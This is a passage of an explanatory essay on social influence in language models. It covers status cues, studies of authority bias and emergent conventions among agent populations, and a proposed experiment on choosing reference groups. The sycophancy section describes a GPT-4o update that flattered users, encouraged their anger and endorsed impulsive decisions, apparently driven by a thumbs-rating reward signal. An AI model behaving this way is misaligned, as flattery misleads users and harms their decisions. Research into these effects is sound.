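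Status labels may matter less when models differ in ability. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that adapted human status experiments, found that models responded to explicit authority when they were equally capable. When their capabilities differed, the difference either outweighed the status labels or interacted with them in complicated ways. Among people, status can override signs of competence. Human learners also use prestige in place of evidence of skill, but a model that defers to the word "professor" may only be repeating an association from its training text.

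### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model defers to the judgment of whoever is present, usually the user. If a user praises their own bad business plan, the model praises it too, but it would criticise the same plan if the user disliked it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

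Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The company, rather than the model, chose whose ratings would shape GPT-4o, both in this decision and when it set the weight of each reward signal.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results from removing each change separately. The thumbs ratings are a plausible but unproven contributor to the problem.

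A newer paper, *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026), compares deference to the user with deference to an outside source. Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions and then suggested a wrong answer, attributing it either to a "verified source" or to the user, who claimed to be an expert. In seven of the models, the source's suggestion reversed between 45% and 88% of originally correct answers, and in most of them it had more effect than the user's. Neither suggestion made the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, give more wrong answers.

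Kumar and Chopra also looked inside some of the models. For each kind of suggestion, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied it, and then removed that pattern while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, the effects on agreement with the wrong answer were as follows:

| Pattern removed | Agreement with the source | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
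| User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |

Two other models gave similar results, but in a fourth the researchers could not separate the effects. Deference to users and deference to sources thus seem to be partly separate, so training a model to stop agreeing with users may leave it just as easy to mislead with a false "verified" note. The experiment covers only factual agreement, not flattery or encouraging bad decisions. Deferring to a verified source is also often sensible, since a model may have no way to check the claim.

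### Groups that settle on a convention

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the opinion the model might follow. Groups of models can also arrive at a convention that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. In each pairing, both agents picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing them if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five pairings, and it wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

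With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth, an older Llama model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when agents showed no preference on their first move. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to the agents' memories. In a version with only two letters, an agent that had matched its partner on the first move nearly always repeated its letter, and one that had failed nearly always switched. By the third move, agents treated the two letters differently even when their records were the same except that the letters were swapped. Repeated pairings then amplified the difference until the whole population used one letter.

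Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter. When there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched, though it took more of them to overturn a letter that the population tended to favour. YS tried a much weaker intervention, in which one speaker voiced doubts about the policy and asked whether anyone else shared them. This set off a large rise in open opposition in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in no more than 26% with any of the other seven models.

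Critics objected that the models might have learned such conventions from their training data, and that it was trivial for an agent to repeat a word that had just worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the game is a standard way to study conventions, and cites the collective bias and the tipping points. Those results show that a population can behave in ways that are hard to predict from one agent's first move, but they don't rule out that models learned how to play coordination games from human text.

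A shared letter is also a norm only in a minimal sense. The agents used it because matching earned points, much as drivers keep to one side of the road to avoid a crash. After five pairings in a population with a different convention, an agent would have no record of the old one. Sherif's participants, by contrast, kept to their group's estimates when they were alone and had nothing to gain by it.

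### What would count as choosing a reference group

A model that changes its answer because the prompt mentions a professor is following a cue that somebody else selected. To show that a model had chosen a reference group, an experiment would need to offer it several possible judges and let it seek out some and avoid others. The choice would also have to affect how the model behaved later, when none of the judges was present.

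None of these experiments meets all three conditions. Laurito's models chose freely, but they chose between products, not between judges of their own work. Weng's models reacted to a group's record but could not leave the group. The GPT-4o update comes closest to the last condition, because users' ratings changed how the model treated people who had never rated it, but OpenAI had picked the raters.

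An experiment could have an agent write a series of reports and let it consult or ignore four reviewers. These might be an expert, a reviewer popular with other agents, one full of praise and one who is simply available. Each would apply an arbitrary standard, such as very short summaries or a stated level of confidence for every claim. The researchers would have to shuffle the standards among the reviewers from run to run, since otherwise an agent might choose the expert only because it liked short summaries.

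The researchers would also have to record how the agent wrote before it met any reviewers, to rule out prior agreement with their standards. After the agent ranked the reviewers, the researchers could randomly assign it to work with its first or last choice. If agents kept to a first-choice reviewer's standard more than a last-choice reviewer's, their preference would have affected whose standard they followed.

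Finally, the researchers would remove the reviewers and all their comments, then ask the agent for a report that nobody would review. If the comments stayed in the prompt, the agent could be following instructions. But a model with no record of earlier conversations can't carry a standard forward, so the agent would need to keep its own notes or receive further training on what had happened. Notes would be weaker evidence than training because a rule in them is also a cue, even though the agent chose to keep it.

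Even an agent that passed might be imitating the ambitious apprentices in its training text, who seek out the strictest master. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict whose standards the agent will follow, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the agent would still follow them in a situation no apprentice has faced.
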